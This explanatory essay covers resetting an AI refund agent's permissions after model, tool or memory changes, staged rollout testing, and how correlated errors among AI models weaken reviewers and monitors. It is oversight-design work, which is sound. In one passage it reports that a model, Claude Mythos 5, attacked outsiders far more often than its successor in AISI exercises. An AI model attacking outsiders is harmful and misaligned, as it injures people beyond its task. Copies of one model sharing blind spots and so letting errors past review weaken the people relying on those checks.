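The rules for amendments could also provide a check on model changes. Nolla may provide only the services in its proposal, and under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), all parties must sign any change to that proposal. Replacing the model therefore requires an amendment if the proposal names the model and version, but if it describes only what the agent does for patients, the company could replace the model and still be providing the service it promised.

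### What each regime approves

The four regimes differ most in what they treat as the approved thing:

| Regime | What the approval covers | Changes that reopen it | Changes that need no new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A device for a stated use, with any changes the FDA accepted in advance | A new intended use, or an unplanned change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Minor changes, and planned changes that pass the agreed tests |
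| EU high-risk AI systems | A system for an intended purpose, as the provider assessed it | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Changes the provider planned for in the original assessment |
| Aircraft | A type design, including its later amendments | Every design change needs approval, but the depth of review depends on what the change affects | None, though unaffected parts can keep their older approval |
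| Utah's pilots | One company's described product and tasks, for a limited time | New tasks or other departures from the proposal | Updates that the proposal already allows, which may include a new model |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't fit in this table because nobody approves those models before release. The rules mostly determine which company is responsible for a modified model.

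All four regimes scrutinize changes in what a product is for, which would include the retailer's decision to let its agent pay large refunds, even with the same model. They treat changes inside the product less consistently. All four rely on the product's maker to notice such a change and judge its importance correctly, which is a weak point for any company that rents its model.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft Utah legislation from 24 November that would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they are running, which patients they use it on, and who must be told about a failure. Under the draft, checking a sample of decisions, or checking them after they have reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary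 agreement like Doctronic's. The state's slides for the medical board also list a "digital residency" for AI systems as a long-term idea, alongside checks for drift in a model's performance.

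## Setting rules for resets and for earning permissions again

A company without a regulator still has to decide which permissions its agent loses after which changes, and it should decide before the next update. A head of customer service who waits until the morning after the update will have a queue of unpaid refunds and will be tempted to assume that the new model is fine.

### Sorting changes by part and by possible harm

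*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists changes that can invalidate the case for using a machine even though nothing has obviously failed. These include a replaced or fine-tuned model, new tools, new tasks or users, and newly discovered hazards. Minor changes may need only tests of whatever they affect, while changes to core behaviour or to the robot's physical authority may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

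The possible harm depends on the permission. Suppose the refund agent has permission to ask customers for a photo, to pay refunds of up to $100, and to pay larger refunds. An unnecessary request for a photo does almost no harm. A wrongful $60 refund is a small loss, but a wrongful $2,000 refund is a serious one that the retailer may never recover. Being able to reverse an error helps only if someone notices it in time, and customers seldom report refunds they weren't owed.

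In the table below, "keep" means full carry-over. "Review" means partial carry-over, where the agent keeps the permission but a clerk checks more of its decisions until the changed version has its own results. "Reset" means the agent loses the permission until it earns it back.

| What changed | Asking for a photo | Paying up to $100 | Paying over $100 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, or a test suggests an unannounced switch | Review | Reset | Reset | New weights can change any decision, for better or worse |
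| Fine-tuning | Review | Reset | Reset | Narrow training can affect unrelated conduct |
| The program that runs the agent | Review | Reset | Reset | It can change which tasks the agent gets right as much as a new model can |
| Instructions | Keep | Review | Reset for refunds the new wording affects | The retailer can usually identify the affected cases, but side effects occur |
| A tool, or the format of its output | Keep | Review | Reset for refunds that use the tool | Old cases don't contain the new tool's results |
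| Routine notes added to memory | Keep | Keep | Review | One note rarely matters, but many can |
| Memory wiped or rewritten | Keep | Review | Reset | The agent may have relied on facts that are now missing |
| A safeguard that can only block payments | Keep | Keep | Keep | It can't cause wrongful payments, though a clerk should watch for wrongful refusals |
| A safeguard loosened, or its fallback model replaced | Review | Reset | Reset | The old safeguard may have prevented errors that never reached the log |
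| New or harder kinds of refund | Keep | Reset for the new kinds | Reset for the new kinds | The old record has few such cases or none |

These entries are judgements, and a retailer with a serious fraud problem might make several of them stricter. If two things change at once, the stricter entry applies. Each permission has its own entry, so an agent can lose one permission after a change and keep the others. Weber and Taneja (2026) use the same principle in *The Digital Apprentice*, where they track an agent's autonomy separately for each skill.

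An agent's old record can still be accurate after a reset. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to present conditions. The 4,600 clean refunds remain a true record of the old model after the vendor replaces it. The agent can also keep working after a reset, with fewer permissions. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent that normally places its own orders may be limited to recommending trades during a severe market disruption. The refund agent could likewise go back to proposing payments for a clerk to approve.

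### How existing schemes raise and lower permissions

Sato's progressive trust draft gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, such as how well its stated confidence matches its results and how rarely it has to undo its own actions. Every score starts at 0.5. The system can recommend more authority only after 20 sessions, and only if all five scores exceed the operator's thresholds, none is declining, and nothing seriously bad has happened in the past 30 days. A person must approve every increase. When an agent is idle, its scores fall at least halfway back to 0.5 within 30 to 60 days, depending on the score.

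Twenty sessions provide little evidence about how often an agent makes serious errors. An agent that makes a serious error in one of every ten sessions would still get through 20 without any about 12% of the time. The draft's rule for reductions is also odd, because an operator can let the system apply the least urgent ones automatically, but the more urgent ones always wait for a person's approval.

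The draft doesn't say what happens to an agent's scores when its model changes. The scores are tied to the agent's registered identity and reset only when it gets a new one. An agent could therefore keep its scores however many times its model is replaced, and an unchanged agent would lose them if the retailer registered it again.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a faster system with four tiers of permission. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. The agent moves up only if its score stays above the threshold throughout those 50 actions, and moves down as soon as its safety score falls below a minimum. Any change to the agent's instructions, configuration or tool definitions triggers a round of tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release.

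AWS gives a model update as an example of why an agent might be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, but its list of changes that trigger the tests doesn't include model updates. The tests would run if a retailer edited the model's name in its configuration, but not if the vendor kept the name and switched the model behind it.

The scoring would not reliably make up for this. At 300 refunds a day, the agent completes 50 in four hours, so its score soon reflects only the new model. But an agent that makes a serious error on 1% of refunds has a 61% chance of completing 50 without one. A more useful part of the design is mixing live work with invented cases whose correct handling is known. If the retailer did this every day, it might notice an unannounced switch.

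### Testing a rule that resets only for a new role

A developer who blogs as mdproctor resets trust much less often. The developer's system attaches trust to a name that combines the model family, the agent's persona and a major version number, such as "claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1". The version number goes up, and trust returns to its starting value, only when the agent gets a completely new role, new authority to make decisions, or much looser constraints. Edits to instructions or memory don't reset trust, which is sensible when the edits are routine notes.

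The rule fails if a vendor silently replaces the model with another from the same family. The agent's role, authority and constraints stay the same, so it keeps its name and the trust it has earned. *Control 2.6*, an unofficial guide to managing model risk in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, reports one such replacement, in which agents using GPT-4o were moved to GPT-5 Chat. Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would also share a name under this rule, although Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1 in AISI's exercises.

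Suppose the trust score counts successes and failures, starting with one of each. After 4,600 clean refunds, the estimated failure rate is 0.02%. The vendor then switches to a model that fails on 1% of refunds. After 400 refunds with the new model, four of them serious errors, the estimate has risen only to 0.1%. After 15 days, when the new model has handled 4,400 refunds and made 44 serious errors, the estimate is 0.5%, half the true rate. These estimates assume that a clerk is finding the errors, which may not be true once the agent pays without review.

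Some developers reduce the weight of old results to avoid this problem. In *Earned Autonomy*, kenschachter multiplies the counts of successes and failures by 0.95 each day and expects the score to respond to a bad model update within weeks. But the multiplication applies only to scores with no new results for a week, so a busy refund agent's old successes would keep their full weight. Even if the multiplication applied every day, the estimate after two weeks would be about 0.6%, and the agent would already have made about 42 serious errors.

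The retailer could fix mdproctor's rule by adding any new model version to the list of major changes, and by testing regularly for changes the vendor hasn't announced. mdproctor also rejects partial carry-over, because there would be no objective basis for deciding how much trust to carry over. That objection is fair if the percentage is chosen in a meeting, but weaker if the retailer can run the new version on old refunds and see what it gets wrong.

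### What each testing step detects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical order for releasing a new version of a system that controls something important. The team first tests the new version on stored cases and in simulations, then runs it beside the old one without letting it act, and then gives it a limited share of the work. The team releases it fully only after testing its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the old version.

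Replaying old refunds finds regressions on familiar cases within hours, but it can't show how the new version handles this month's fraud. The retailer should also check the results for each kind of refund separately. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal regressions that overall scores miss.

In a parallel run, the new version receives every live case and logs what it would do, while the old version makes the decisions. This adds current cases and live data to the testing. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested upgrades to a simulated robot arm. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults they detected before release, and parallel runs found the other 40%. One kind of fault, unstable retrying, appeared only in the parallel runs. But the new version never speaks to a customer during these runs. If it would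 have asked for a receipt and the old version didn't, nobody learns what the customer would have sent.

Giving the new version a small share of the work fills that gap. AWS recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests watching a share of that size for 24 to 48 hours. For the retailer, that would be at most 60 refunds, enough to reveal a broken payment form but few enough to miss a rare mistake. A version that makes a serious error on 1% of refunds would have a 55% chance of handling all 60 without one.

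Conditions can also change during the trial. If the retailer compares one week of the new version with the previous week of the old one, a holiday sale could make either look worse. The retailer should instead assign refunds to the two versions at random over the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that teams should use experiments, rather than custom, to decide how long to compare versions and how large a decline should trigger a return to the old one.

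Widening the release exposes the new version to rarer cases. It may still miss slow effects, such as fraudsters gradually learning which stories work.

### The refund agent changes models

Suppose the retailer lets the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without review, and it handles 300 of these a day. The vendor announces a new model and will keep the old one available for two months. The table calls for a reset, so the new version cannot pay refunds without review. The old version keeps its permission and continues to pay refunds while the retailer tests the new one.

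Having both versions saves the clerk a lot of work, because the clerk needs to check only the refunds where they disagree. Where they agree, any serious error by the new version is one the old version would also make, and the old record already puts the rate of those below 0.1%. If the versions disagree on 2% of refunds, the clerk checks about 92 out of 4,600.

| Step | Refunds | Days | What the clerk checks | The trial ends at |
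|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 4,600 old ones | 1 | About 92 changed decisions | The second serious error |
| Parallel run | 4,600 new ones | 16 | About 92 disagreements | The second serious error that only the new version makes |
| One refund in ten | 300 | 10 | All of them, before payment | The first serious error |
| Half of all refunds | 1,050 | 7 | All of them, the day after payment | The second serious error |

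The trial takes about five weeks and about 1,530 checks, a third of what the clerk would need to review 4,600 refunds from scratch.

If the new version makes no serious errors of its own in the parallel run, the retailer can be 99% confident that the rate of such errors is below 0.1%. Adding the limit on errors both versions share gives an overall limit of 0.2%, with 98% confidence. This limit is weaker than the old version's, so the retailer should keep checking a random sample after full release.

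If one such error appears, the retailer extends the parallel run to 6,636 refunds, the number in the reactor test that Littlewood and Wright describe, and ends the trial if a second appears. Ending the trial at the first error would reject too many good versions. A model that adds one serious error per 10,000 refunds would fail a test requiring 4,600 clean refunds 37% of the time, compared with 13% with the extension.

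The third step tests the new version in its own conversations. If it makes a serious error on 1% of refunds there, it has a 5% chance of completing all 300 without one.

In the last step, the retailer goes back to the old version after the second serious error. A version that fails on 0.5% of refunds would trigger this rule 97% of the time, and one that fails on 0.02% would trigger it 2% of the time. The retailer should also go back if the two versions' approval rates differ by more than six percentage points. If both would normally approve 70% of refunds, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 370 trials. This check could reveal a model that gives in too easily to customers, even if the clerk has become careless.

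Reviewers can become careless in a long trial. Weber and Taneja warn that a low rate of corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped looking closely, and they recommend planting test cases. If the retailer plants 50 wrong decisions and the clerk misses ten, the retailer's counts of serious errors are probably about a fifth too low. Their rule for promotion is also flawed because it requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three assessment periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could not be promoted.

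Going back to an old version also takes preparation. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration, since an old model may not work properly with newer data or tools. AWS sets a target of going back in under five minutes and wants teams to rehearse it every quarter. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, going back restored a safe, working system only about 80% of the time. An upgrade can also break the recovery procedure. In their example, a robot's new gripping skill omits a check that the procedure needed. The refund agent's new version might rewrite its memory in a form the old version can't read properly, so the retailer should save a copy of the memory before the trial.

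Some payments may still be waiting at the bank when the retailer goes back. Shajari's system handles this by numbering each state of an agent's authority. If a trading agent's limits shrink while an order is in the queue, the number changes, and the system rejects the order until it is reauthorised. The retailer could similarly hold queued refunds until a clerk checks them.

If the vendor switches models overnight and withdraws the old one, the retailer can't compare the two. From that morning on, each payment should need the clerk's approval while the retailer replays the 4,600 old refunds. The clerk would then have to check every live refund for at least 16 days to rebuild the record.

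### The cost of resetting too often

Frequent resets can keep an agent from ever regaining its full permissions. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an agent spends at least two weeks only observing, then at least four weeks making recommendations, and people must accept more than 95% of them. It may act alone only after that, for example by paying refunds within limits. It can reach the highest level after a further eight weeks without a critical incident.

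*AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), by the compliance company RuleMesh, reports that a change of model resets the framework's evaluation entirely. The Cloud Security Alliance's own article doesn't mention this rule. If it applied, the refund agent couldn't pay refunds alone for at least six weeks after each change of model. Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor after eight weeks. At that pace, the agent could pay refunds alone for at most two weeks in every eight and would never reach the highest level.

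The length of a trial in weeks is also a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. An agent that handles 300 refunds a day can complete 4,600 in 16 days, but one that handles three a day would need more than four years. A better rule requires a set number of refunds and a short minimum period, so that the trial includes weekends and the end of a month. An agent with very little work may never justify the cost of a full trial, and the retailer could keep the clerk instead.

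Strict rules can also discourage repairs. Suppose the agent sometimes confuses the day and the month in a date. If every edit to its instructions took away the agent's permissions, a manager might leave the fault alone or describe the repair as too small to count. The retailer can avoid this by allowing changes that only reduce what the agent does alone to take effect without a trial. It could immediately send refunds with ambiguous dates to the clerk, then test the repair on those refunds.

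Several proposals also favour quick reductions. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires a person to authorise every increase in autonomy but allows decreases without authorisation. shyanming, in *Earned, Not Configured*, would let anyone lower an agent's permissions in an emergency, with only a log entry afterwards. *Making Agents More Consistent* also proposes paying for continued parallel runs with a percentage of the money the agent saves, which would protect the retailer's checks from the next budget cut.

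Staged upgrades can make an agent safer but less successful at its tasks. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, the robot succeeded at 67.4% of tasks with staged upgrades and 72.9% when every upgrade went live immediately. But by the sixth round, 60% of the immediate upgrades led to unsafe behaviour, and none of the staged ones did. The lower success rate is clearly worth accepting for payments over $100, but probably not for requests for photos.

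### Small changes that add up

Lenient rules, by contrast, can let small edits add up to a large change without a reset. Suppose the retailer accepts any edit that changes fewer than 1% of the agent's decisions compared with the previous version. Twenty edits that each change 0.5% could alter as many as 10% of the decisions, even though every edit passed. Under mdproctor's rule, too, no number of edits to the instructions would trigger a reset.

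The retailer can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one that earned the record, as the FDA expects of device makers. For example, it could replay the same 1,000 refunds after every edit and count the decisions that differ from the original version's. It should first run the original version twice, to learn how many decisions differ by chance. If a new version's count exceeds that number by more than 20, the agent goes through the full trial. If it passes, later versions are compared with it instead.

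Changes the retailer intended should also count towards the limit. If a new policy gives customers 60 days to return goods instead of 30, the agent should decide some cases differently, but the old record doesn't show how well it handles those cases.

The fixed set of 1,000 refunds will gradually become less like the agent's current work, so the retailer also needs to run full trials at set intervals, such as every ten edits or six months, whatever the results on that set. Both figures are arbitrary. A retailer that finds nothing wrong in several full trials could reasonably space them further apart.

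The retailer can count changed decisions using only the original version's saved answers, but going back requires the version itself, which is a good reason to schedule trials well before the vendor's retirement date. An old version can also become less safe while it is out of use, for example if fraudsters discover a trick that works on it, so the quarterly rehearsal should include recent fraud cases. Once the vendor retires the old model, the clerk may be the only fallback, so the retailer should keep enough staff who can process 300 refunds a day.

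## What many copies prove, and how far their errors coincide

At 300 refunds a day, one copy of the refund agent takes 16 days to complete 4,600. A thousand copies would take about 22 minutes. But the copies have the same weights and instructions, and therefore the same weaknesses, so many of those refunds may amount to one test repeated. The faster record may not spare the head of customer service another five-week trial.

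### Pooling the records of identical copies

If the copies have the same weights and scaffold, and the retailer assigns refunds to them at random, a clean refund by copy 12 is as good evidence about copy 900 as it is about copy 12. The retailer can therefore pool the refunds from all the copies and calculate one bound that applies to each of them. But if copy 900 gets all the large refunds, the other copies' success with small ones is weak evidence about it.

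Pooling works less well once each copy keeps its own notes, because the combined record then limits only the average failure rate, and an individual copy can be much worse. Suppose 1,000 copies have each handled five refunds without a failure since they began keeping separate memories. A copy whose notes made it fail on one refund in five would still have a 33% chance of handling all five correctly, and would raise the average failure rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Based on those five refunds alone, the 99% upper bound on any one copy's failure rate is 60%.

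The retailer can avoid this by restarting every copy each night from the same saved memory, or by giving the copies a shared memory that changes only when a person approves a new note. With a shared memory, the pooled record still describes every copy, but one bad note affects all of them.

Running more copies also doesn't widen the range of conditions they meet. A thousand copies watched for a week all work through the same courier strike, the same sale and the same fraudsters' tricks. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears in one week out of 20, and the agent always falls for it. The retailer has a 95% chance of watching a week without it, whether it watches one copy or a thousand. To sample more weeks, it has to wait for them or replay old cases from other seasons.

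### Correcting for refunds that share conditions

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people on each street, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. They use a correction, usually credited to Leslie Kish, that also works for groups of refunds:

equivalent number of independent refunds = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of refunds, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two refunds in the same group. At ρ = 0, knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the other. At ρ = 1, the whole group succeeds or fails together.

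The formula comes from the variance of the observed failure rate, which measures how much that rate would differ between samples. For n independent refunds with failure rate p, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation between each refund's outcome and those of the m − 1 others in its group multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent refunds that would produce the same variance.

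Suppose the 4,600 clean refunds came in groups of 100 that shared conditions, such as the same product on the same day, and ρ was 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the record is worth about 773 independent refunds. The 99% upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Other values of ρ give:

| Correlation within groups of 100 | Equivalent independent refunds | 99% upper bound on the failure rate |
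|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,600 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2,312 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 773 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 46 | 9.5% |

These bounds are approximate because the formula corrects the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of a run with no errors. The same ρ can also arise in different ways, which lead to different exact bounds. If most groups had no risk of error and the agent failed on about 5% of refunds in the remaining groups, the exact bound would be about 0.5%. If the refunds in most groups had nothing in common, but one group in 20 consisted of identical cases, the exact bound would stay close to 0.1%.

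The retailer can't estimate ρ from serious errors when it hasn't seen any, but it can check whether smaller faults, such as unnecessary requests for photos, bunch together by day, product or copy. It can also reduce the effect of the correlation by spreading out the clerk's checks, which adds no extra work. If the same 4,600 refunds came from 460 groups, ten from each, they would count as about 3,170 independent ones at ρ = 0.05, and the bound would be about 0.15%.

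Adding copies can't overcome the correlation either. If the retailer treats a whole week as one group, that week's refunds count as at most 1/ρ independent refunds, or 20 at ρ = 0.05, however many copies it runs. That value of ρ is probably too high for a whole week, since most refunds in a week have little in common. But even at ρ = 0.001, the week would count as at most 1,000 independent refunds, which gives a bound of about 0.46%. A trial with a thousand copies therefore still has to run for a minimum number of weeks.

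### When errors come in runs

Errors can also follow one another in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers. One is the failure rate, x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure on one task leads straight to a failure on the next. The chance of n clean tasks in a row is

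(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

When λ = x, a failure has no effect on the next task, and the formula reduces to the (1 − x)^n behind the usual zero-failure bound. When λ is larger, failures come in runs with long clean stretches between them. An agent that fails on 1% of refunds independently has practically no chance of completing 4,600 without an error. With the same overall failure rate, the chance is about 1% if each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and 62% if each has a 99% chance. If a failing agent never recovers, the chance of a clean run is 99% at any length.

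Because of clean stretches like these, a longer clean record can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence. In Salako and Zhao's examples, allowing a 5% chance that failures come in runs is enough to cause this. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that a failure makes the next one less likely, has almost no effect.

Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, lists reasons why failures might come in runs. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions can become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. The first could happen to an agent that writes itself a mistaken note after one refund and reads it before the next. The follow-up also finds situations in which a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a clean one, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against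 long runs of failures.

These are worst cases, and the retailer can make them less likely by starting every copy from the same saved state for each refund.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This works well if the programs fail independently, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that 27 programmers at two universities worked from the same specification without communicating. Their programs had to decide, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more.

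The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, even though they hadn't copied from one another.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

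Voting still helped on average. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. But more than half of the original 387 came from a single very bad program, which the other two members of any group could outvote. About two thirds of the groups had no failures. The others averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program alone. In those groups, voting did little or nothing to correct mistakes that two members shared.

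Voting among programs helps less when the same model wrote them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty code and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same fault. Counting shared test failures can therefore understate how alike two programs are.

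Copies of the refund agent are more alike than any of these programs. Suppose the retailer has three copies consider the same refund and follows the majority. If each copy has a 10% chance of a random slip, voting reduces the error rate to 2.8%. But if the model misreads a clause of the refund policy and gets such cases wrong 90% of the time, voting raises the error rate on those cases to 97%.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove a related result about training. They consider a developer who trains several models on the same data. Retraining can remove an error caused by chance events during training. But if the data lacks a rare kind of case, every model may fail on it, and in general only more data will help. A second vendor's model is therefore most useful when its training data covered cases that the first vendor's missed, but customers usually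 can't check whether it did.

### How often language models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and compared some of the ratings with human ones.

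For the multiple-choice questions, they looked at cases where two models were both wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer:

| Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only for the Hugging Face models, added about 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and architectures. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than having the same developer. A retailer that replaces a mediocre second model with an excellent one may therefore get a better reviewer whose remaining mistakes are more like the agent's own.

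The refund agent can only pay or refuse, so two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, and this measure of agreement on wrong answers is always 100%. The retailer instead needs to know how often the models are wrong on the same refund request.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how closely different models' errors coincide. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models now, forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly better than consulting one.

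Some questions had closed as early as 2019, so the models might have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as with them. This check would miss a question if only one model had learned the answer, or if a model had learned it but gave it 95% confidence or less.

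The way Spiro measures errors is a bigger problem. Two forecasters who worked independently and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would make both wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Part of the correlation among the three models must therefore reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. The correlation is good evidence that asking a second model won't remove much uncertainty about the future, but weaker evidence that the models reason alike.

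*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related, with the majority view of 100 people taken as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Treating the models as one group of nine, Kish's formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

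*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tests more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three together were worth 1.4 independent judges. Among the most capable models, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between the capable models' errors and those of much smaller open models was only 0.07.

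Having more equivalent independent votes isn't enough reason for the retailer to hire the smaller models. Adding five of them to six capable ones doubled that number from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The three best models alone reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

A retailer can also overstate its evidence by counting each model's vote as a separate refund. If ten models grade the same 100 refunds, the retailer has 1,000 votes but still only 100 refunds. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each case once.

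### Whether difficult questions explain the agreement

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object to earlier measurements of agreement between models, including the one by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote. They argue that agreement is excessive only relative to some baseline. Two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam, for example, haven't necessarily copied from each other. They say many studies nonetheless use a baseline that treats all questions as equally difficult.

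Suppose two models never make mistakes on easy refunds, which are 90% of the total, and each fails on 20% of the hard ones. Each has an overall failure rate of 2%. If the retailer ignored difficulty, it would expect both to fail on 2% × 2% = 0.04% of refunds. But even if their errors on hard refunds are independent, both fail on 10% × 20% × 20% = 0.4% of refunds, ten times as many.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with a standard method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some remained and seemed related to the models' origins, such as who made them.

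The result also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared almost independent, but they appeared more correlated as other companies' models were added. This is because a question that only OpenAI's models get wrong looks like a hard question if no other models are tested on it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so this method alone can't determine whether the models share faults.

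Two of the other studies also tried to account for difficulty. Kohli estimated it from how much the 100 people disagreed about each item. If the models had voted independently, their accuracies imply that the vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the errors of small open models, and adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation among the capable models.

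Neither result fully answers the objection. Items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. The small models are also a poor guide to what is hard for capable models, because the two groups' errors had so little in common. A question may be hard for every capable model but not for people or small models, and whether to call that a hard question or a shared fault is partly a matter of definition.

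The retailer needs only the 0.4% to estimate how many wrongful refunds will get past both models, whether the cause is shared faults or difficult cases. Separating those causes matters to a researcher studying whether similar training makes models think alike. But if the test cases were unusually hard, the figure will overstate how often both models fail in ordinary work.

### What a second reviewer adds

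The retailer might replace the clerk with a second model that reviews each proposed payment. Suppose this reviewer misses 5% of the agent's serious errors, and the retailer adds another with the same miss rate. If the reviewers miss errors independently, both will miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% of those errors. But if 60% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects both, such as the same misreading of the refund policy, that cause alone makes both miss 3%. Chance overlap among their other misses adds about 0.04 percentage points.

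| Reviewers | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 | 
|---|---|
| One | 50 |
| Two, independent | 2 or 3 |
| Two, with 60% of misses from a shared cause | About 30 |
| Three, with the same shared cause | About 30 |

With a shared cause, the second reviewer catches 40% of the first one's misses instead of 95%, and a third adds almost nothing. The assumed 60% is not extreme, since it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between the reviewers' misses, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models on a different task.

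The reviewer could be another copy of the agent or a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each starting without the original conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

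The difference may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The study also has data problems. Song excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the program that saved the files, and could not check the rest of the same-model reviews against the original output. The same-model reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds, and the main comparison used the highest count. The study gives a retailer reason to try a different model, but not to expect it to catch a third more errors.

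The effect of self-review also depends on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), asking an agent to review its own draft had opposite results for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The paper's likeliest explanation is that Claude had already done more checking while writing, so the review had less to add.

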